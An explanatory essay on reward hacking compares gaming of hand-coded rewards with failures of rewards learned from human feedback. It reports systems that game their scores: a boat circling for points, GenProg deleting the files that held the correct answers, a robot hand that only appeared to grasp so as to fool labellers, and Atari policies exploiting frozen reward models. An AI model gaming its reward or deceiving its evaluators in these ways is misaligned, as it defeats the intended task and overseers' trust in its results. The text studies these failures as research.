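# Hand-coded reward errors and failures of rewards learned from human feedback: what carries over from one to the other

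## Two ways to give a learning system a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical score, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to collect more reward. Training is guided only by the reward, so if the reward differs from what the designers wanted, the system can learn behaviour that scores well but is of no use to them. OpenAI's post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case in which a boat in a racing video game circled a lagoon collecting points and never finished the race.

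The boat that circled a lagoon for points was rewarded with the game's own score, which a programmer had written. When developers later turned language models into assistants, they often had people compare outputs and fitted a second model to those choices to supply the score. The boat's behaviour may still tell us something about these language models, since in both cases training pushes a system towards a high score that stands in for what the developers want. But a person watching the boat would have seen at once that it was going in circles, and OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the behaviour.

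The policy is the system being trained, a rule that turns observations into actions or, for a language model, a prompt into text. The training algorithm changes the policy to raise its return, the sum of its rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which a designer has to define the reward signals and those signals alone determine whether a decision counts as optimal.

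The intended goal is what the designers want, whether or not any reward expresses it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car, for which the intended goal would include arrival time, passenger comfort, compliance with traffic law and much else that is hard to measure and harder to weigh. Designers therefore optimise a proxy, meaning any reward that takes the place of the intended goal. To measure the gap between the two, experimenters usually pick another reward function to represent the intended goal, keep it hidden from the policy, and call it the true reward.

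A hand-coded reward is computed by a rule that a person wrote, such as a game score or a formula for distance travelled. When the policy is a language model, the rule may be a test suite that runs the model's code or a checker that compares its answer with a known one. Such a programmed grader is also called a verifiable reward. A learned reward comes from a reward model, which is fitted to human judgments of behaviour. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, means training a policy against a learned reward. Kaufmann and colleagues trace its modern form to work on learning from preferences published in 2011, though the name came a decade later.

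### One backflip, rewarded twice

In June 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind's safety team trained a simulated one-legged robot, the Hopper, to do backflips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) sets the result beside that of a reward which OpenAI's own staff had spent two hours writing. Their formula was:

`reward = backroll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × vel_act + 0.05 × backslide)`

Here `backroll` is how fast the robot's body rotates backwards, `height` is the body's height, and `backslide` is how fast the robot travels backwards. The term `vel_act` multiplies the force applied at each of the three joints by the speed at which that joint is turning and adds up the results, so it is large when the motors are driving the leg hard. Since `backroll` multiplies everything in the bracket, a robot that does not rotate gets no reward however high it jumps. If it does rotate backwards, each unit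 of height adds 30 per cent of `backroll` to the reward. The formula contains no term for completing a turn or for landing on the foot. Presumably a robot of this build has to do both to keep rotating, and in practice the formula worked.

The other version learned its reward from a person's judgments instead of a written formula. About 900 times, the person watched two short video clips and picked the one closer to a backflip. This took less than an hour of the person's time, while the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience. Both robots did backflips, but OpenAI found the one trained with the hand-coded reward "a lot less elegant" than the one trained with the learned reward.

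That verdict needs some caution, because the people who preferred the learned backflip may well have been the people whose feedback trained it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) records that the feedback came from its authors, and nobody measured elegance in any other way. The paper also lists the backflip among behaviours for which it was "unclear" how to write a reward by hand, yet a six-line function produced one. The comparison supports the more modest claim that, on a task that is easy to recognise but awkward to describe, an hour of judging did at least as well as two hours of writing a reward function.

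### From a person's choice to a number

A person cannot score every moment of 70 hours of robot movement. Christiano and colleagues instead had people judge less than 1 per cent of the policy's interactions with its environment, and fitted a reward model to those judgements to score the rest. They collected labels, fitted the reward model and trained the policy at the same time.

Software cuts clips of one to two seconds from the policy's recent behaviour and shows them in pairs to a labeller, the person whose judgments train the reward model. The labeller marks one clip as better, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the software discards the pair. In the experiments that used hired contractors, an average answer took three to five seconds. The contractors worked from written guidance. On the standard Hopper task, for instance, where the goal is to move forward, they were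 to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to use height only to break near-ties. A learned reward can therefore be based on a written rule that a person applies by eye.

Next comes the step from choices to numbers. The reward model r̂ (the hat marks an estimate) gives a number to each moment of behaviour. Write R₁ for the sum of those numbers over clip 1, and R₂ for the sum over clip 2. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise choices into scores, gives the probability that the labeller prefers clip 1:

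P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

The predicted probability depends only on the difference between R₁ and R₂. It is 50 per cent if the two are equal, about 73 per cent if R₁ is one point higher, and about 95 per cent if R₁ is three points higher. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

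The fit then adjusts r̂ until its predictions agree with the recorded choices as well as possible. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single pair is:

loss = −[μ(1) × log P(1 preferred to 2) + μ(2) × log P(2 preferred to 1)]

The symbol μ records the label. If the labeller chose clip 1, μ(1) is 1 and μ(2) is 0; for a tie, both are one half. When the labeller chose clip 1, the loss is 0.31 if the reward model gave that choice a probability of 73 per cent, and 1.31 if the probability was 27 per cent. Training lowers the total loss over all pairs collected so far.

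Labellers make mistakes, so "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" assumes that 10 per cent of their answers are random. This caps the predicted probability that a labeller will prefer either option at 95 per cent, and limits how much a single careless answer can distort the fit. The method also fits several reward models to different samples of the labels and averages them. Labellers are sent the pairs on which these models disagree most, although choosing pairs this way made performance worse on some tasks.

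The last step is ordinary reinforcement learning, with r̂ in place of a game score. The policy learns about human judgment only through this fitted reward. In the 2017 method, labellers kept judging the policy's current behaviour during training, so the reward model could be corrected as the policy changed. This is called online feedback. A frozen reward model receives no new labels while the policy trains against it. A version of the 2017 method that used only labels from the start of training did poorly.

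Christiano and colleagues tested the fit on tasks that already had a hand-coded reward, which they hid from the policy and used as the true reward for scoring the outcome. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. In other runs, a program replaced the labeller and always chose the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 of these synthetic labels, the policies did slightly better than policies trained directly on the true reward, perhaps because the fitted reward gave some credit to behaviour that usually leads up to success. The synthetic runs show that the fitting can recover a simple hand-coded function well enough to train on, but because they involved no human, they cannot show how faithfully a labeller's choices express the intended goal. The researchers had to alter the robotics tasks before people could label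 them, because the standard rewards subtract points for large forces at the joints, which a person watching a video cannot see.

### The version for language models

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, using GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. A labeller read a prompt with four possible responses and picked the best. The reward model gave one number to each whole response, and the researchers fitted it with the same formula as before, but with four terms in the denominator instead of two.

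Text brought a difficulty with it. A language model starts out able to write fluent prose, and training on the reward alone can destroy that ability. Ziegler and colleagues expected that optimising even a simple score for positive sentiment without any constraint would lead to incoherent text. They therefore trained the policy on a modified reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

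In this formula:

- x is the prompt and y is the response;
- r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that response;
- π(y|x) is the probability that the policy in training gives to y after the prompt x;
- ρ(y|x) is the probability that the starting model, before any reinforcement learning, gives to the same response;
- β is a number that sets how heavily departures from the starting model count;
- R(x, y) is the reward that the policy receives in the end.

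If training has made a response ten times as probable as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the policy loses 0.23 points for producing it. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between π and ρ, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The subtracted term is therefore called the KL penalty.

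The penalty encourages variety, since a policy that always gives the same answer has moved a long way from its starting model. It also keeps the policy near the kind of text the reward model was fitted on, where its scores are meaningful. In their experiments on style, Ziegler and colleagues had labellers judge only the style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. A hand-written term thus specified part of the task. In this respect, the reward in RLHF combines a learned score with a hand-coded correction.

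Later work kept the formula but changed other parts of the method. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) went back to comparing pairs and collected labels in large batches between rounds of training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. The contractors who supplied the training labels agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. In both papers, ρ was a model already trained on human-written examples.

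### Misspecification and reward hacking

Misspecification is a mismatch between the reward as defined and the intended goal. It is a property of the reward and does not always cause damage. The backflip formula is misspecified because it has no term for landing, but the robot still flipped. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) also applies the word to learned rewards, because labellers may give misleading feedback or the reward model may generalise badly from the judgments it was fitted to.

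Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high proxy reward but fails to achieve the intended goal. It has proved difficult to define exactly, and proposed definitions differ in which behaviours they include.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. In one example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms that matter equally. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom happens to be unhackable, but this is rare once the comparison includes every possible policy, even those that choose at random. A proxy is then unhackable only if it orders all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant.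 Practically every imperfect reward can therefore be hacked, whether a programmer wrote it or it was learned from human labels. The result shows only that hacking is possible. It doesn't establish how often training finds a policy that the proxy wrongly prefers, or whether this happens as readily with one kind of reward as with the other.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a more recent definition, under which hacking occurs where the proxy reward for an action in a given situation is far above the true reward. The definition covers both preference learning and hand-crafted objectives, but for learned rewards "far above" has no meaning until the proxy and true rewards are on a common scale. The Bradley-Terry fit determines only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every response's score would leave every prediction unchanged.

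Laidlaw and colleagues avoid that problem by using correlation, which does not depend on scale. They start from a base policy, meaning ordinary behaviour that the designers had in mind or on record. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy earned. For example, average vehicle speed is a fair proxy for good traffic flow as long as people drive as they usually do. For a learned reward, the natural base policy is the model whose outputs the labellers judged. They found this kind of hacking in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, and in RLHF. Their threshold is strict enough to exclude a summariser that pads its text to score higher with the reward model but still writes better summaries than its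 starting model did. The looser definition given above leaves such cases to judgment.

The related term overoptimisation means training on a proxy reward past the point where raising it further worsens performance on the intended goal. It also applies to both kinds of reward.

None of these definitions specifies where the reward came from, so the same terms can describe the boat and a language model without implying that the same thing went wrong in both. The definitions also cover failures that have little to do with the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed reward signals from environments with too few constraints, where the scoring may be reasonable but the policy avoids doing the task by exploiting a bug or omission in the simulator. The usual remedy in that case is to repair the environment, though the boundary is fuzzy, according to the paper, because reward and environment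 define a task together.

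## The early gaming cases, sorted by who or what supplied the reward

Most of the gaming cases that researchers recorded before 2020 involved a reward written by a programmer. *Specification Gaming Examples*, an undated copy of DeepMind's public list of such cases, has 60 entries dated before 2020. The reward was learned in seven of them, and a person had written the scoring rule in 47. In some of those 47 cases the rule was a poor stand-in for the goal, while in others the rule was reasonable and the simulated world was faulty.

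### The boat and the brick

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, most players understand that the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. The policy learned to circle a lagoon where three targets reappear after being knocked over, timing its circles to hit each target just as it came back. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but its score was on average 20 per cent higher than that of human players.

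On most of the course, a boat that races towards the finish also scores well, because it hits targets on the way. But where targets return quickly enough, the boat scores more by staying there than by moving on. *AI Finds A Way* suggests that the policy would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different places or if there had been no lagoon. Someone who read only the scoring rule would have had little chance of spotting the problem.

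The game's designers, not OpenAI, wrote that rule, and they wrote it for human players. Those players already know what a race is and treat points for targets as an extra, whereas a learning system has only the points. The score still counts as a hand-coded reward, but the designers never meant it to define the task, and the mistake was using it that way.

The same thing happened later with NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the lowest level and return to the surface. A program can easily detect success, but success is so rare that rewarding it alone gives a learning system nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore commonly train on the in-game score, which also counts killed monsters and collected gold. In a 2021 competition, according to *AI Finds A Way*, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels to kill monsters.

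In the Lego case, researchers wrote the reward for a learning system. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. Rewarding only the finished stack did not work, because random movement hardly ever produces one. The researchers therefore added smaller rewards for intermediate steps, called shaping rewards. In the published version, reaching the brick earned 0.125, grasping it 0.25 and stacking it 1.

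The designers inferred a grasp from the brick's height. The arm got the grasping reward if the brick was at least 3 cm above the table, since such a height was "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". But they measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, which Krakovna and colleagues identify as the bottom face. When the brick lies upside down, that face is on top, high enough to count as lifted. The arm learned to collect the reward by flipping the brick over instead of grasping it.

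Krakovna and colleagues present the flipped brick as a badly specified final outcome, and describe a reward for the height of the bottom face. In Popov and colleagues' account, the fault was in the reward for an intermediate step, and the final reward correctly required the bricks to be stacked. The difference affects how much the case can tell us, because the published weights gave a stack four times the reward of a grasp. Flipping the brick was therefore probably the behaviour that training reached first, not the one with the highest available reward. A more thorough search might have moved on from flipping to stacking, but in the boat race it would not have favoured leaving the lagoon.

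Popov and colleagues found two other failures with these rewards. In one, the arm gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In the other, it never let go, because it would have lost the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. Once they had fixed these problems, the trained policy stacked the bricks in 95.5 per cent of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. They also found a way to train the arm without shaping. They started training attempts at points along a successful run, so that the arm was often close to finishing, and then a simpler hand-coded reward, given only for the completed stack, was enough.

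### Faults in the simulator

In a 2019 video, the programmer Code Bullet tried to train a simple simulated figure to walk, but it hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. *Specification Gaming Examples* attributes this to a quirk in Box2D, the physics software: one leg clipped into the other, and the overlap produced "phantom forces" that pushed the body along. The score presumably rose with distance travelled, which is a reasonable way to reward walking. The same contortion would not have moved the figure on a real floor, so the mismatch was between the program's physics and the physics its author had in mind.

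*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of stories from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms, describes a similar case in which the mechanism is clear. These algorithms score a population of candidate designs, copy the best with random changes, and repeat. The scoring rule, called the fitness function, serves the same purpose as a hand-coded reward, although an evolutionary algorithm selects among many candidates while reinforcement learning adjusts a single policy.

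Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that advanced in small time steps. To save computation, the simulator took longer steps for bodies made of fewer cells. The population evolved towards bodies of only a few cells, for which the steps were so long that the lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back out, and repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift swiftly across the ground. As with the walker, the researchers changed the simulation and left the score as it was. They raised the minimum body size, increased the damping on contact and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

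### Fitness functions that people wrote and then rewrote

Other cases in the same collection involved no bug. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures built from connected blocks and scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would develop limbs or move like snakes, but he got tall, rigid creatures that converted their height into speed by falling over, and some that somersaulted to go further. They did move quickly, but the scoring rule didn't require the motion to come from the creature's own efforts. To prevent this, Sims let each creature settle before scoring began.

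Peter Krcah changed his scoring rule to fix one problem, and the new rule led to another. He wanted creatures that jumped, and first scored them on the greatest height reached by their centre of gravity. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but also some static towers that scored well because they were tall. He then scored the greatest distance between the ground and whichever block had started out lowest, so that height alone no longer earned a high score. Some scores rose nearly tenfold, which looked like a great success until Krcah watched the creatures. They were long thin poles with a few large blocks on top. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and somersaulted, falling head first as the foot swung up into the air.

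GenProg is a program that evolves repairs for faulty software. Its fitness function was the number of tests a repaired program passed, much like the test suites later used as programmed graders for language models. In an evaluation by MIT Lincoln Labs, the tests for a sorting program checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. Other tests compared a program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted those files, and then it and all the other candidates received full marks. When researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none.

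### Whether the reward or the environment was at fault

*AI Finds A Way*, a self-described sequel to the 2018 collection, has 26 stories from across machine learning. Two of them, both about the strategy game StarCraft II, illustrate its distinction between flawed reward signals and loosely constrained environments. In the first, researchers rewarded simulated soldiers for damaging enemy units or their shields. Some enemies can regenerate their shields, so the policies repeatedly let the shields recover and then attacked again. This was a fault in the reward. In the second, the soldiers left the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in program then took over and fought competently for them, which raised the reward. The paper treats this as a fault in the environment because the researchers responded by changing what happened at the boundary. If they had instead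 penalised the soldiers for the handover, the paper says, it would have counted as a flawed reward.

Sometimes the simulated world and the scoring rule cannot be separated even in principle, because the same model serves as both. Lehman and colleagues report a project that searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using a physicists' energy model as the fitness function. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched their model, but the next search broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

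The larger difficulty in comparing hand-coded with learned rewards is that this division does not separate cases by who supplied the reward. *AI Finds A Way* lists CoastRunners under flawed signals, along with the simulated hand that learned to look as if it was grasping an object, whose reward came from human judgments. Its environment cases include one where a learned model failed. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate the video game Doom, then trained a policy to play inside the imitation. The policy found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting, and even made fireballs vanish as they formed. They say such a policy usually fails in the real game because it exploits situations far from the model's training data. A policy can therefore exploit a learned model even when no model was trained to supply the reward.

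### Counting DeepMind's list

*Specification gaming examples in AI* (Krakovna, 2018) introduced the master list, which began as a merger of several earlier lists, and invited readers to submit more cases through a form. By April 2020 it held around 60 examples. The surviving copy has 62, of which one dates from 2021 and one has no date. The table covers the other 60, using the list's dates.

In this count, hand-coded rewards include fitness functions and conditions for winning, and learned rewards include models fitted to examples of success as well as to human judgments. The hand-coded entries are further divided into faults in the scoring rule and faults in the environment. The rule was at fault if it would still have favoured the same behaviour had the simulator, game software, data and hardware all worked as the designers assumed. Otherwise, the environment was at fault. An entry counts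 as shaping if a published account describes the reward as given for steps towards the task.

| Source of the reward and type of failure | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded: flawed shaping reward | 4 | CoastRunners, Lego stacking, a bicycle that circled its destination |
| Hand-coded: other flaw in the scoring rule | 16 | Sims's falling creatures, the empty list that passed as sorted |
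| Hand-coded: simulator bug or other fault in the environment | 27 | Code Bullet's walker, the vibrating soft robots |
| Learned: fault in the reward model or its code | 6 | Atari policies that exploited errors in a reward model |
| Learned: deceived labeller | 1 | The hand that appeared to grasp |
| No explicit reward | 3 | Simulated animals that ate their own young |
| Source of the reward unclear | 3 | A program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing |

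Some of the assignments between rule and environment are debatable. In one experiment, researchers evolved neural networks that were meant to learn during their lifetime which objects were food and which were poison. Food and poison always alternated, so networks could score well by reversing their last action without looking at the object. Lehman and colleagues classify this as a misspecified fitness function. The table lists it as a fault in the environment because the researchers fixed it by shuffling the order and left the score unchanged.

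The division between hand-coded and learned rewards is much firmer. Even if all six entries in the last two rows involved learned rewards, hand-coded ones would still outnumber them 47 to 13. Most of the early recorded cases did exploit rules written by people. But more than half of the 47 involved simulator bugs or other faults in the environment, which a better-written reward might not have prevented.

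### What a majority of hand-coded cases can show

A list like this shows that a kind of failure happens and in how many forms. Its hand-coded entries run from 1983 to 2019 and cover evolutionary search, reinforcement learning and electronic circuits, so the problem is not limited to one algorithm or laboratory. But the list cannot be used to estimate how often either kind of reward fails, because it leaves out the systems that worked. To take invented numbers, suppose researchers had trained 10,000 systems on hand-coded rewards and 100 on learned ones. The list's 47 hand-coded failures and seven learned ones would then mean that learned rewards failed about 15 times as often. If researchers had trained 1,000 systems of each kind, hand-coded rewards would have failed nearly seven times as often.

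Nobody knows how many systems used each kind of reward, but the dates suggest that hand-coded rewards were far more common. Few deep reinforcement learning systems used learned rewards before Christiano, Leike and colleagues published their method in 2017. Of the 28 entries in the list from before that year, none clearly involves a learned reward. Of the 32 dated 2017 to 2019, seven do. Researchers had fitted rewards to human data earlier. Popov and colleagues cite robotics work going back to 2011 that derived cost functions from demonstrations, but none of those projects appears in the list. Their rewards may have worked as intended, or people may just not have submitted examples of them failing.

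The list also drew heavily on a few sources. Fourteen of the 60 entries came through Lehman and colleagues, who had asked for anecdotes on digital evolution mailing lists and chosen 32 of the 90 submissions for a "greatest hits" collection. Researchers in that field normally write their fitness functions by hand, so this source added a block of hand-coded cases. The seven learned-reward entries come from only four research projects, and the list credits five of them to Jan Leike, who worked on learned rewards himself. Without his contributions, the list might have contained only two learned-reward entries.

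Krakovna's post also limited its list to behaviour that was clearly a hack, rather than just a suboptimal solution. A burning boat going round in circles is easy to recognise as a hack, but a policy that has learned to get high scores from a reward model with slightly worse work may not qualify until someone compares its output closely with the intended goal.

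## Failures of learned rewards recorded from 2017 to 2019

By the end of 2019, much of the direct evidence about how learned rewards fail came from a few experiments by overlapping groups of researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. The experiments were small, but they allowed measurements that most anecdotes about hand-coded rewards did not. In the Atari experiments, the game's hidden score was the true reward, so the researchers could measure how far the learned reward departed from it. They could also remove one part of the method at a time and see what went wrong.

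### Labels gathered only at the start

In one set of Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the beginning of training. A program that read the game's score supplied roughly 5,000 labels per game, so mistaken judgments cannot explain the results.

In Pong, a player wins a point by getting the ball past the other player's paddle. The policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. When labels kept arriving during training, 3,300 were enough to match or come close to the results of training on Pong's own score.

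Christiano and colleagues explain that the policy's behaviour changes as it trains, so a reward model fitted only to early behaviour captures only part of the true reward. They don't say which part was missing in Pong, but it was probably the value of winning points. A paddle that moves at random often misses the ball and rarely gets it past the opponent, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and few won ones. A reward model could learn from them that losing a point is bad and learn almost nothing about winning one, in which case it would rate an endless volley as close to perfect play.

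*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested the same weakness on nine games. The policies first imitated recordings of an expert player, then trained for 50 million steps on a learned reward. In the fullest version, the reward model received 500 comparisons at the start and 6,300 more spread over the rest of training. In most runs, a program again labelled the comparisons. With labels arriving throughout training, the policies beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games and exceeded human performance in Pong and Enduro, a driving game.

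The researchers then took the reward model from the best run of each game, froze it, and trained a new policy against it from scratch. The new policy did not do significantly better than online training in any game, even though its reward model had already been fitted to all the labels. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and the reward predicted by the frozen model kept rising while the game score plummeted. These were the three games Ibarz and colleagues had added because they are so hard to explore without demonstrations.

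The exploits appear only in videos accompanying the paper, but its text suggests why they were possible. The learned reward agreed with the game score better over 1,000 steps than over 25, so the model could be about right on the value of a long stretch of play and still be imprecise about when the points arrived. For a hypothetical example, a model that begins to give credit as the player approaches a key would reward a player who keeps approaching the key and never picks it up.

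Comparisons also give little information about how much better one clip is than another. A clip worth 11 points and a clip worth 100 get the same label when each is compared with a clip worth 10. The reward model can learn the difference only if it happens to see pairs that link the two. In games where points are rare, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, many pairs are ties because neither clip scores. All of these problems can occur even when the labeller is careful. Many different reward functions fit the same data, so a reward model can generalise badly even from correct labels, which *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) later listed as a fundamental problem.

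Ziegler and colleagues recorded an extreme case in text when they trained GPT-2, without the KL penalty, to raise a sentiment score from a classifier fitted to Amazon reviews. The policy continued every opening passage with nearly the same nonsense, including "easily easily easily". The classifier's average score for this output corresponded to a 99.97 per cent probability that the text was positive. A bonus for variety changed the nonsense but did not make it readable. Nobody had judged the policy's own outputs to train the classifier, so it was not strictly a reward model, but it was a frozen, fitted score and failed in the same way.

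### Four places where an error can enter

Ibarz and colleagues distinguish four possible causes of a low game score, so a low score alone does not show that the policy has exploited its reward. With any labeller, the reward model may fit the labels poorly, or the policy may be too weak to maximise the reward it is given. Human labellers may also mark the wrong clip by mistake or pursue a goal that differs from the game's score.

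The researchers plotted the learned reward against the true one, where perfect agreement would put all the points on a straight line. With synthetic labels the agreement was reasonable in most games, so they ruled out poor fit as the general explanation for low scores. But the plots used only the play of a policy that had trained successfully alongside the reward model, and agreement there is little evidence of agreement on behaviour that the policy never tried. In Montezuma's Revenge, the synthetic labels produced a well-aligned reward model by this test, yet a new policy still learned to exploit a frozen reward model for the same game.

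The failure in Seaquest is hard to assign to a single cause. The player commands a submarine that has to surface for air, and the policies never learned to surface. They averaged about 500 points, against 12,400 for the same algorithm trained on the game's own score. The comparison is uneven because the labels covered less than 1 per cent of the policy's experience. Ibarz and colleagues also attribute the failure partly to their own set-up, in which they had replaced the breaks between games with a small penalty. A policy that stayed under water could make up for the penalty by shooting more enemies. The labels also did not reflect how many more points the game gives for bringing divers to the surface. A hand-coded penalty and a learned reward both contributed to the failure, and collecting new labels did not fix it.

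The researchers estimated that human labellers made mistakes in 5 to 10 per cent of comparisons. They then added errors to the synthetic labels at various rates to measure the effect. Error rates similar to the humans' made little difference in most games but lowered performance considerably in Montezuma's Revenge.

Policies also behaved oddly when the labellers' goal differed from the game's score. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labellers marked down clips in which the character died, although the game does not subtract points for dying, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the labellers put hitting the ball ahead of scoring points, so it sometimes helped to let the ball drop, because the restart offered an easy hit. Labellers also favoured clips in which the policy seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, apparently to encourage it, and this trapped the policy in repetitive,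 fruitless behaviour.

With both the dropped ball and the flipped Lego brick, the reward gave credit for a step towards the goal, and the policy earned that credit in a way that did not serve the goal. The Lego designers wrote their intermediate reward down, while the Atari labellers supplied theirs one comparison at a time, perhaps without noticing. The paper has only one run with human labels for each game and label schedule, which is too few to show how common such habits are.

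### Labels that favoured the wrong behaviour

The clearest early case of a misled labeller comes from OpenAI, which describes a simulated robot hand meant to grasp an object while a person judged its behaviour on video. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The reward model may not have been at fault. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth, which solved the problem in that task.

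The post doesn't give the number of labels or a success rate, so the case shows that such a failure can happen, but not how readily. Unlike the endless volleys, this failure had to be fixed by changing what the labeller could see. More labels from the same camera would probably have made it worse, since each would have further trained the reward model to count the hovering hand as a success.

On the game Q*bert, Christiano and colleagues' policy never learned to beat the first level with human labels, though with synthetic labels it eventually performed almost as well as a policy trained on the game's score. They suspect that short clips of the game are confusing and hard to evaluate.

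Ziegler and colleagues met a related problem in language, where the labellers could see everything they needed but apparently did not always read it closely. They trained a policy to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using labels from freelance workers, hired through Scale AI, who picked the best of four summaries. The instructions were to penalise inaccuracy and did not cover copying. After 60,000 labels, the policy had become a "smart copier", in the paper's words. Of the sentences in its summaries, 71 per cent on Reddit and 98 per cent on news came word for word from the source. It was selective about which sentences it copied, and usually skipped an uninformative opening such as a greeting.

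The policy was trained on tens of thousands of human judgments, and labellers preferred its summaries to those written by people for 96 per cent of the Reddit posts and 84 per cent of the news articles. But copying the first three sentences of the source, which a programmer could do in a line or two of code, got better results. Labellers preferred the copied sentences to the human summaries for 97 per cent of the Reddit posts and 89 per cent of the news articles, and to the policy's summaries for 55 and 60 per cent.

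Copying made the summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that 26 of the copying policy's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate. For a model trained only to imitate human summaries, the counts were 8 and 19, because it paraphrased badly, swapping names or running sentences together. The copying policy would have done what its designers wanted if accuracy had been their only goal.

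Accuracy does not explain why labellers ranked copied sentences above the human summaries. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that the researchers disagreed with the labellers, and found the human summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message. Their explanation is that labellers wanted to work fast and could quickly spot and select a summary that copied the source. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, and the researchers say only that the policy "may be exploiting" such habits. Some of their other figures fit the explanation. On Reddit summaries, two of the researchers chose the same option 61 per cent of the time. The paper gives two figures for agreement between a researcher and a labeller, 38 and 46 per cent. Random choice would give 25 per cent.

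Ziegler and colleagues refitted the reward model 19 times as new judgments of the policy's current output came in. The new labels helped by the labellers' own standard, since in about two-thirds of comparisons they preferred the resulting policy to one trained on 60,000 labels of the starting model's output. But the same workers supplied the new labels, with the same habits, and those habits were harder to catch because labels had to come back within about 30 minutes. Scale AI tested its workers with questions whose answers trusted labellers had agreed on, but the summaries in those questions came from the starting model, so they looked less and less like the ones the workers were judging as training went on.

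Ziegler and colleagues concluded that data quality was the limiting factor and proposed collecting labels in large batches, which would leave time for checks. For its next summarisation project, OpenAI hired a small group of contractors and put far more effort into the quality of their labels, according to a newsletter summary of *Learning to summarize with human feedback*.

### A reversed sign

Another failure in the same project came from a programmer's mistake. While reorganising their code, Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so that the policy earned most for the text that the reward model scored lowest. Such a mistake would normally produce gibberish, which is easy to notice. But the bug reversed the sign of the KL penalty as well, and the policy went on writing natural language while it sought negative sentiment. (Reversing both terms of the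 published formula would reward the policy for drifting away from ordinary text, and the paper does not explain why this did not happen.)

The labellers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. A bug had flipped the sign of the reward, so the policy soon wrote only such text, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during the run and found out only when it had finished. They suggested that any labeller should be able to stop a run, as workers on a Toyota production line can stop the line by pulling a cord.

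The labels and the reward model both apparently worked in this case. The error was in hand-written code that passed the score to the training algorithm. Because the bug reversed the reward, the better the labels and reward model identified offensive text, the more precisely training favored it. New labels could not have helped, because the bug would have turned each correct judgment into an incentive to do the opposite. RLHF still contains a good deal of such hand-written code, and a fault there can do as much harm as a fault in a hand-coded reward.

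### How far fresh labels repaired the exploits

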